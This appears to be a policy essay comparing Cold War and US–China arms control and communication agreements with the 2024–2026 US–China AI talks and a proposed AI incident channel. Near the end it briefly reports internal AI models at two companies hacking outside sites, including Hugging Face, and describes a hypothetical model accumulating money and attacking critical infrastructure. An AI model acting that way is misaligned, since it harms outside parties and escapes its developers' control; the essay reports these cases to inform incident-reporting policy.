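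The arms transfer talks were about limiting sales of conventional weapons to poorer countries. Moscow agreed to begin them in December 1977 after American prodding, as NZPA's *New talks on arms* reported. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1978), the Americans still had no specific regional proposals in April 1978, so they decided to discuss general rules first. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade* counts four meetings, which produced agreement on some principles and terminology but not on specific limits.

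After one of the 1978 rounds, the State Department predicted concrete results from the next, in Mexico City. That round lasted ten days and ended on 15 December with a promise to meet again but no date, according to NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag*. The talks never resumed, although Gromyko offered in June 1979 to restart them. Carter told him that the United States would want to begin with regions where neither country had long-standing commitments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1979). That would have excluded South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Ethiopia, among them some of the main arms customers.

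The anti-satellite talks went through three rounds in 1978 and 1979. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on Carter's arms control policy, technical definitions were one obstacle. Negotiators had to decide what counted as a weapon, since any spacecraft that can approach a satellite might also damage it. Moscow insisted on including the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown.

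The *Preface* adds that many of Carter's smaller arms control initiatives lost importance after the hostage crisis in Iran began in November 1979 and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. All three sets of talks had already stopped meeting by then, so these events can explain why the talks did not resume but not why they stalled.

Talks on a chemical weapons ban and a complete nuclear test ban also stalled in those years. In both, the Soviet side refused on-site inspections. The two countries held direct talks on chemical weapons from 1976 to 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), and a worldwide convention did not open for signature until 1993. Both sets of talks were arguably narrow, since each concerned one kind of weapon or activity, but each aimed for a complete ban, so they fit better with the large treaties.

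### Two warning centres

On 2 September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would share information from the radars and satellites that warn of missile attacks, according to FAS. The two projects that followed were a permanent centre in Moscow and a temporary one for New Year 2000, when many people feared that older computers would misread the date and produce false alarms.

The temporary centre worked. The two defence ministers completed the arrangements in September 1999, a few months after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia had damaged relations, and the United States agreed to pay, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*. About three and a half months later, on New Year's Eve, nineteen Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado. The foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military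 Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* notes that the two governments were then quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya.

The permanent centre should have been easier, since the two militaries had just rehearsed it. Clinton and Putin signed the *Memorandum of Agreement* (White House, 2000) at their Moscow summit on 4 June 2000, 21 months after the first announcement. The plan was to spend about $7 million and finish the centre in June 2001, according to *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (Nextgov, 2000).

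The project then stopped over taxes and who would pay for an accident. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, a Pentagon official said in a Fox News report about three years after the original announcement. The official hoped to begin testing at the end of 2002. Admiral James Ellis, an American commander, later cited cost-sharing and liability as reasons for the delay, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. Lawyers for the two governments were still discussing liability in Moscow in June 2008, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008).

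Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, recalls that the two countries were "very close to opening" the centre. Its failure to open also weakened a second agreement. *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) reports that in December 2000 they had promised to use the centre to notify each other of planned missile and space launches.

The temporary centre avoided most of these problems. It was on American soil, so nobody had to import American equipment into Russia, and one government paid for everything. It also had a deadline that legal disputes could not postpone. The permanent centre's summit deadline applied only to signing the agreement.

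### Six possible causes of speed

Writers on the five main agreements usually credit some mix of six causes: earlier groundwork, no need for intrusive inspection, a decision by a leader, a summit or other fixed date, no need for ratification, and terms that required little money and interfered little with what either military still wanted to do.

| Case | Groundwork | No intrusive inspection | Leader's decision | Fixed date | No ratification | Low cost |
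|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1991 initiatives | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Moscow Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Temporary centre | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
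| Threshold treaty | Partly | At first | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Peaceful explosions treaty | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| Permanent centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-satellite talks | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No text | No |
| Indian Ocean talks | No | Partly | Partly | No | No text | No |
| Arms transfer talks | No | Partly | Partly | No | No text | No |

Several of these ratings are arguable, but some patterns would hold even if a few ratings changed. How little the governments had to give up comes closest to separating the talks that produced an agreement from those that did not. According to Timerbaev, both superpowers had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s, so the threshold treaty banned tests they no longer much needed. The 1991 initiatives and the Moscow Treaty mostly removed weapons that were already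 surplus. The three failed talks under Carter would have restricted things the governments were still doing. For example, American Foreign Relations records that around the time of the arms transfer talks, Carter gave preliminary approval to sell Iran another $12 billion of advanced weapons.

This explanation can become circular, because a government that signs an agreement seems in hindsight to have wanted little of what it gave up. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs thought the test ban would seriously harm the country, and they supported it only after securing the safeguards. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that American military leaders usually have to be won over with money for other weapons. An agreement may therefore seem to have required little sacrifice partly because the government compensated its opponents at home.

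The need for inspection affected how long the talks lasted more than whether they succeeded. The threshold treaty and the peaceful explosions treaty are the best evidence, and the long dispute over underground tests before 1963 also supports this. The Indian Ocean and arms transfer talks failed even though they probably did not depend on inspectors, since warships and large arms deliveries are hard to hide. But verification did contribute to failure in a case Perkovich describes. Attempts to limit nuclear weapons with ranges under 500 kilometres got nowhere, partly because nobody could reliably tell whether an aircraft was carrying a nuclear or an ordinary bomb.

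Ratification affected only how long agreements took to enter into force. The Hotline and Incidents at Sea agreements took effect at once, while the four treaties took from eleven weeks to more than sixteen years. The Senate was not always the only cause of delay, since Russia's parliament also had to approve the Moscow Treaty.

Summits and leaders explain less than most accounts suggest. The Hotline, the test ban and the 1991 initiatives had no summit deadline. Carter and Brezhnev's only meeting, in Vienna in June 1979, produced SALT II but no anti-satellite agreement. Carter also began all three of the failed talks, so a leader's support at the start was not enough. Leaders helped more when one question remained and they could settle it on the spot, as Nixon and Brezhnev did with the 150-kiloton limit.

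The evidence on whether earlier groundwork helps is mixed. The failed talks had little of it, but so did the talks that produced the naval agreement. The peaceful explosions treaty had very strong groundwork, with a companion treaty just signed and experienced delegations, and still took eighteen months. Groundwork also shortens negotiations partly by moving work into the years before they begin.

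The permanent warning centre had all six supposed advantages but never opened. Nobody had listed agreement on tax and liability as a condition for success, because it had not been a problem in the other cases. The Hotline annex settled such matters, down to who would rent each section of cable, but the 2000 memorandum left some similar questions open.

Political relations are a seventh possible cause and are hard to separate from the other six. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, wrote for CSBA, an American defence think tank, that remaining goodwill after the Cold War made the Moscow Treaty "relatively quick and easy" to negotiate. Sokov argues that arms control rose and fell with the wider relationship throughout the Cold War and that governments can rarely isolate it from that relationship. The Indian Ocean talks fit his argument. The temporary centre and the naval reviews are exceptions.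 The two militaries completed the centre months after a serious quarrel, and the reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. Both had few political implications, and officers did most of the work.

### How far sixteen cases go

The five main agreements, four minor successes and seven other attempts make sixteen cases. In thirteen (81 percent), the governments reached an agreement or announced matching pledges. In ten (63 percent), they also put the agreement or pledges into effect within two years. The other three were the two treaties that did not take effect until 1990 and the permanent warning centre. Counting the threshold treaty as a success, because both sides kept to its limit from 1976, raises the total to eleven (69 percent). With the original ten successes, adding the chemical weapons and complete test ban talks as failures lowers the rate to 56 percent.

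These rates are well below five out of five but still fairly high, and they are very uncertain. If the sixteen were a random sample of independent attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval around 63 percent would run from about 39 to 82 percent. But the attempts are neither random nor independent. The six failures are effectively three separate episodes, because the three without a text took place under one president within about two years, and the two delayed treaties shared a verification dispute.

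The causes are even harder to test. Six causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve of them. For instance, low cost and missing groundwork point the same way in all three failed talks, so the record can't show which mattered more. A historian could also find a seventh or eighth cause that fits just as well.

The list probably still leaves out many failures. Formal talks left records, but proposals that one government rejected in a single meeting are much harder to find. Two years before the 1991 initiatives, for example, the Americans refused to discuss Gorbachev's idea of removing tactical weapons from ships. If Bush had not later taken it up, few people would now remember it as a failed attempt at a narrow agreement. Including every rejected proposal would lower the success rate, perhaps by a lot.

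The results also depend on when someone compiles the list. The test ban would have counted as a failure in January 1963, and the threshold treaty in 1985.

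## Narrow US–China agreements and the AI talks of 2024 to 2026

All sixteen cases so far involved Moscow. Washington and Beijing concluded five narrow security agreements of their own between 1998 and 2015, most of them within months of agreeing in principle. These are a more obvious precedent for an AI accord because the same two governments would have to carry it out. In crises, however, their telephone links have worked much worse than the Moscow–Washington Hotline did in 1967.

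### Five agreements, 1998 to 2015

| Agreement | Starting point | Text | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement | Announced October 1997 | Signed January 1998 | 12 weeks |
| Leaders' hotline | Announced October 1997 | Signed April 1998 | 6 months |
| Defence telephone link | Announced November 2007 | Signed February 2008 | 4 months |
| Encounter rules | Chinese proposal, June 2013 | Signed November 2014 | 17 months |
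| Cyber pledge | Talks in Washington, September 2015 | Separate statements, September 2015 | 2 weeks |

The first three intervals leave out earlier work because they start when the two governments announced an agreement in principle. For the maritime agreement, that work followed an incident in October 1994, when an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea and Chinese fighters flew out to meet the American aircraft. The Pentagon had been asking for the defence telephone link since about 2004, so the link took around four years from the first request.

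The maritime agreement was a modest version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set up regular meetings between the two militaries to discuss safety, but it contained no rules for captains or pilots. Those came only in 2014, after President Xi Jinping proposed them to President Barack Obama at a 2013 summit in California. The rules first covered ships, and the two governments added a section on aircraft in September 2015.

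The cyber pledge was the fastest of the five. In late August 2015 American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets by Chinese hackers. Xi, who was due in Washington a month later, sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, for several days of talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal secrets for its own companies. They signed no joint document. Measured from 2013, when American officials began making the complaint publicly, the agreement took about two and a half years.

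The agreements on conduct have a mixed record. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but that the drop had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the cyber pledge. By November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency was accusing China of violating the pledge. As for the encounter rules, the Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after the presidents restored military contacts in November 2023. Pilots' behaviour seems to have depended more on the state of relations than on the rules, although the American count is the only one available.

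### Calls that nobody answered

The leaders' hotline began working in May 1998 and failed its first serious test a year later. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang didn't take the call until 14 May.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had dealt with Chinese commanders, but for hours neither the military nor the foreign ministry would take his calls. China held the crew for 11 days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement until September.

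The defence telephone link, which was supposed to help with this problem, carried its first call in April 2008, about six weeks after the signing. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

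One explanation for these silences is that Chinese officials cannot speak to a foreign government in a crisis until the leadership has settled its position. If so, a channel between technical offices with standing permission to exchange information might work better than a line between ministers. But Beijing has also withheld military contact deliberately, as a protest, and a better-designed channel could do little about that. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime consultations, along with other talks, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The consultations resumed only in April 2024. The US Navy, by contrast, sent its delegation to Moscow for the annual review in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

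These lines have another weakness for AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* identifies gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The gap in expertise is probably the least familiar. Suppose thieves steal the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. A defence minister may pick up the telephone at once and still be unable to say whether the model is dangerous or what the other government should look for.

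### Geneva and after

The presidents agreed at their November 2023 meeting in San Francisco to open official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy specialists who wanted an end to American export controls. The description of the teams in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* partly supports this. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from China's science ministry and other technical agencies.

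The meeting produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to restrictions on chips. Singer counts the round as a failure. Geopolitechs judges it less harshly, arguing that a first meeting between rivals mostly prepares for later talks. That argument would be more persuasive if a second round had followed soon. The governments agreed to hold one, but their next reported official dialogue on AI came 28 months later, under a different American president.

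The most substantial result of 2024 came in November, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed at that level, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself.

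The commitment to human control was only a statement, though, and neither government has to show that it is complying. It also leaves much open. For example, a president who orders a launch because of an AI system's false warning has still kept human control in the literal sense. Still, the commitment gave later negotiators wording to build on, and it required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

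### The May 2026 decision to talk

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". But Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Guo spoke more broadly of improving AI governance for the common good. These aims are compatible, but nobody had yet said which the dialogue would pursue. No talks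 on the subject became public until September.

### Eight hours in New York

Bessent discussed the subject with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for economic policy, on 20 September. They and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

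Bessent later said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Delegates from the two countries had already discussed AI in 2024, so the ministry was presumably counting from the new arrangement agreed in May.

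The change of negotiators matters more than the numbering. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva round, but the officials who handle trade now run the AI talks. This lets the AI talks take place regularly, because Bessent and He have to meet anyway. But trade disputes can now disrupt them, and neither man commands the cyber agencies or armed forces that would deal with many serious incidents.

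Huxiu suggests that an incident CNN reported on 18 September prompted the American proposal. According to CNN, during the conflict with Iran that spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to examine the movements of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they were unaware of the case.

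The commentary infers a connection from the dates but acknowledges that neither government has made one. The idea predates CNN's report. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) argued for a dedicated line two years earlier, much as Schelling and Gorkin had argued for the Moscow link before any government took it up. The two presidents had also agreed to talks on AI four months before the report. At most, the report may have made a notification mechanism easier to defend in public.

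At first, Trump did not defend it in public. On the morning of 24 September he posted that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi said beside him at the White House that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both. They are short enough to compare line by line:

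| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish |

The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese passage uses only "AI", as does the bulletin in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference doesn't matter yet, because both governments mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble later. Most specialists use "superintelligence"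 for systems far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary chatbot could argue that the American text didn't cover it.

The verbs also differ. In the American text, the dialogue already existed on 25 September, while in the Chinese text the two sides had only agreed to create it. The difference is probably just one of drafting, since in both texts the November meeting is the "next" exchange, which makes the New York talks an earlier one. In both texts, the channel was still to come.

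Neither passage defines an incident or describes the equipment, the offices at each end or the time allowed for a reply. By contrast, an annex to the 1963 Hotline memorandum settled who would rent each stretch of cable. Each government's published AI passage is three sentences long, and only one of those sentences concerns the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which appeared a few hours before the White House released its version, described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement, and the two passages do little to change that assessment.

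The channel therefore looks either very quickly agreed or unfinished. The announcement came only five days after the New York talks, but it promised a channel without establishing how it would work. The telephone links of 1998 and 2008 were also promised before their details were settled, and negotiators then needed six and four months, respectively, to reach a signed document. At that pace, a text for the incident channel would appear between late January and late March 2027.

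### What would count as an incident?

Berkowitz noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, this was also the main disagreement in the talks. The American proposal referred to serious threats to national security, and the Chinese side did not want Washington to decide alone what qualified. Huxiu does not name its source, but the dispute is plausible because a government that sets the threshold can demand reports from its rival and exempt itself.

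Whether the United States would have had to report the cargo ship case depends on the definition. Under a broad rule, it would have had to tell China that an American analyst's chatbot had nearly caused the boarding of a Chinese vessel. China would surely want to know, but the Pentagon would surely resist, because the message would reveal how it gathers intelligence on shipping and because the boarding never happened. A narrower rule, limited to attacks or accidents that cross a border, would not cover the case.

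Bessent gave a partial answer in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes the channel as a way for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". If that wording reflects an agreed rule, each government would report on models from its own country. Such a rule would work well for a stolen or runaway model but poorly for the cargo ship case, where the problem was how a military used a model that may have worked no worse than usual.

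He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, more than six weeks after the announcement, he still spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

This line may overlap with a second one, because in September the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI-guided drone strayed into the other side's airspace, the message could reasonably go through either line. Having two lines is safer if both work, but it gives each ministry a reason to wait for the other to call.

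### The hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures and unresolved disputes. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

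The meeting produced two results on AI, both thinly documented. The first concerns guardrails. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have them, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo is a financial news aggregator and doesn't list the guardrails. The Reuters version is safer to rely on, and it describes only a shared opinion. Trump had said in May that guardrails made little sense between competitors and in September that he wanted no change, so his November position may change too.

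The second result is more specific. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version is much broader, since it would cover even a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react. The second would exempt such weapons and forbid only starting a major operation without a human, which no general is likely to want to do.

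Even the weaker version covers more than the Lima statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But the White House issued the Lima statement in writing, whereas the Shenzhen commitment rests on one official's recollection in a television interview the next day. The Shenzhen commitment would not have prevented the cargo ship scare, because people took part in that operation throughout, and some of them believed the chatbot before one person doubted it.

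The talks have at least continued despite some disputes. In early September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "distillation", training a model on another model's answers, but the Chinese delegation still came to New York. According to Huxiu, Greer kept chip controls off the agenda there, although chips were what the Chinese side had most wanted to discuss in Geneva. The test ban negotiators similarly left out underground explosions, but in this case the United States has kept tightening the controls in the meantime. None of these disputes was as serious as the bombed embassy or the collision near Hainan, so they are little guide to whether anyone will answer in a real emergency.

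### What exists on paper and what works

| Step | Form | Working mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries of one meeting | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Written statement on nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese announcement and American interviews | Led to the September talks |
| New York, September 2026 | Separate accounts of one meeting | None |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Parallel written statements | Next exchange due in November |
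| Incident channel, September 2026 | Parallel written statements | Not known to be running |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | Prepared remarks | None |
| Guardrails, November 2026 | Spoken remark by Trump | None |
| Human involvement, November 2026 | Spoken account by Bessent | None |

None of the nine steps in the AI talks has produced a known text that both governments signed, unlike the agreements of 1998, 2008 and 2014. The talks have instead rested on separate statements, as the cyber pledge did.

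It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' hour together, or talks between officials around it, as the exchange. It is also unclear whether the channel has begun to operate.

The trade talks give some idea of how long a mechanism can take to start. At their May 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade to choose goods for lower tariffs. The White House said in late September that the board was in operation. Ng reports that it first met on 13 November, by video, seven weeks after that statement and six months after the summit. Choosing tariff lines is different work from staffing an emergency desk, but the same officials are responsible for both, and an announcement that the channel is open would not prove that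 it was working.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, about 12 weeks after the September announcement. Their predecessors took roughly that long to turn the maritime agreement of 1997 into a signed text. The summit would be a natural occasion to sign something on the incident channel. AsiaOne expects the two presidents to deal there with the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The truce is the only item that will change on a set date if they do nothing.

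## Which past agreements an early US–China AI accord resembles

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 clearly resembles the 1963 Hotline. Both connect rival governments without limiting what either may build. If AI accords in general resemble the narrow agreements of 1963 to 2002, a forecaster could expect them within months of talks starting.

That argument depends on three claims, each only partly true: that early AI accords will deal with communication and conduct, that the old agreements were quick because they were narrow, and that the conditions that made them quick exist now.

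### What early accords will cover

The talks so far support the claim about communication and conduct. Apart from the channel, Bessent has spoken mainly of exchanging testing methods and keeping humans in charge of AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the purpose of a confidence-building measure. Trump has shown little interest in anything more restrictive. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi was keener on coordination. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, which is still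 some way short of proposing a limit on development.

One objection is that trade officials run the talks, which Fudan University expected to pull the dialogue towards trade-related matters, including export controls. An accord that covered chips would not be narrow, because chips are at the centre of the rivalry. But the American side kept chip controls out of its September proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing may not accept that for long. According to McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations essay, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

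Pressure for real limits could also grow. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. A serious accident could quickly get the two governments discussing limits, but they would still have to define what they were limiting. Their next accord or two will therefore probably stay narrow, though what will follow is much harder to predict.

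### Did narrowness make the old agreements quick?

Some narrow talks failed, including those on the Indian Ocean and arms transfers, and the permanent warning centre never opened. A narrow subject was therefore not enough to produce a quick result.

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia, thinks US–China talks lack the fear that drove the US–Soviet agreements of 1963. He argues that US–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, and that the Hotline and the test ban followed within about nine months of it. Chinese leaders have never been through anything similar, so on this account the speed of 1963 is a poor guide to how quickly talks with Beijing will move. He slightly exaggerates how little was achieved before the crisis, since the nuclear powers observed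 a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961. But the history of the Hotline supports him, because both governments had proposed some form of link before the crisis and neither had pressed for it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Moscow Treaty and the US–China agreements on telephone links were quick because they required little of either side and the leaders had a reason other than fear to want them, such as a summit. The first two followed no comparable crisis, and the United States and China signed the telephone agreements four to six months after announcing them. A narrow subject removes the disputes that take longest to settle, but leaders still need a reason to want an agreement.

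A narrow scope may do more to help an arrangement last than to help the two sides reach it quickly. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, based on the US–China maritime consultations and similar talks, that a dialogue lasts when the two sides meet regularly, keep it narrow and each get something of practical or strategic value from it. Even the maritime consultations stopped for almost two years after Beijing cancelled them in 2022.

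### Conditions in late 2026

Three kinds of AI accord are worth separating, because the conditions that helped earlier agreements are present for some and absent for others.

| Condition | Incident channel | Human involvement in military decisions | Verified limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier groundwork | Partly | Partly | Little |
| No intrusive inspection | Yes | Yes, if it is only a pledge | No |
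| Leaders' decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed date | Partly | Partly | No |
| No ratification | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Low cost | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Much of the groundwork for an accord is unofficial. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing spent five years discussing AI in national security, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Such meetings can produce useful terms, but they don't commit either government. The G20 summit in Miami gives officials a date to work towards, though the presidents don't have to sign an AI text there.

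Political relations are fair but fragile. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the détente. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust. That is a reason to start with the channel, which needs less trust than a limit.

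The closest the United States and China have come to a shared AI scare was in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents alarmed specialists, but they were far less frightening than the prospect of nuclear war within days. The Center for American Progress argues that they could still influence Beijing, because the Communist Party probably fears a runaway American model more than a Chinese one. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what Chinese leaders privately think.

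The ratings for the incident channel are encouraging, but the permanent warning centre would have scored at least as well in 2000.

### Incident channel: a link or a duty to report?

An accord that only sets up a communication link would resemble the Hotline. If it also required the governments to report incidents to each other, it would be closer to the 1971 accident measures agreement, which named events that required a warning. In 2024, Ruhl proposed an AI version of the 1971 agreement that might also require notice of large training runs or new military systems that use AI. In one of his examples, an American drone in the South China Sea loses contact with its swarm, and the US military tells China that whatever the drone does is unintended. In another, China learns that a model built by a company in a third country is accumulating money and trying to break into critical infrastructure.

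The comparison with 1971 is weakest where private companies are involved. The two governments owned every weapon the 1971 agreement covered, so news of an accident would travel up a military chain of command to the people responsible for sending the warning. But companies own most of the advanced AI models. A government can report only what a company tells it or what its own agencies find out, and the company may hesitate to tell it for fear of lawsuits or of worrying customers.

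Bessent has described the channel as covering serious incidents involving a country's own models. If it had existed in July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Washington would arguably have had to tell Beijing. US officials would first have needed a prompt account from OpenAI. They would then have had to decide whether an attack on another company was serious enough to report, and how much they could say without helping someone repeat it.

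Chinese officials would face the same difficulty. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from Concordia, an AI safety organisation, cited in a Jewish World Review column. Publishing test results differs from reporting accidents, but a company that routinely does neither will probably be slow to report an emergency.

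A duty to report incidents also needs a definition of an incident. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected negotiators to begin with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Shared wording would not be enough, either. Liu (2026) points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" after the May summit but meant different things by it.

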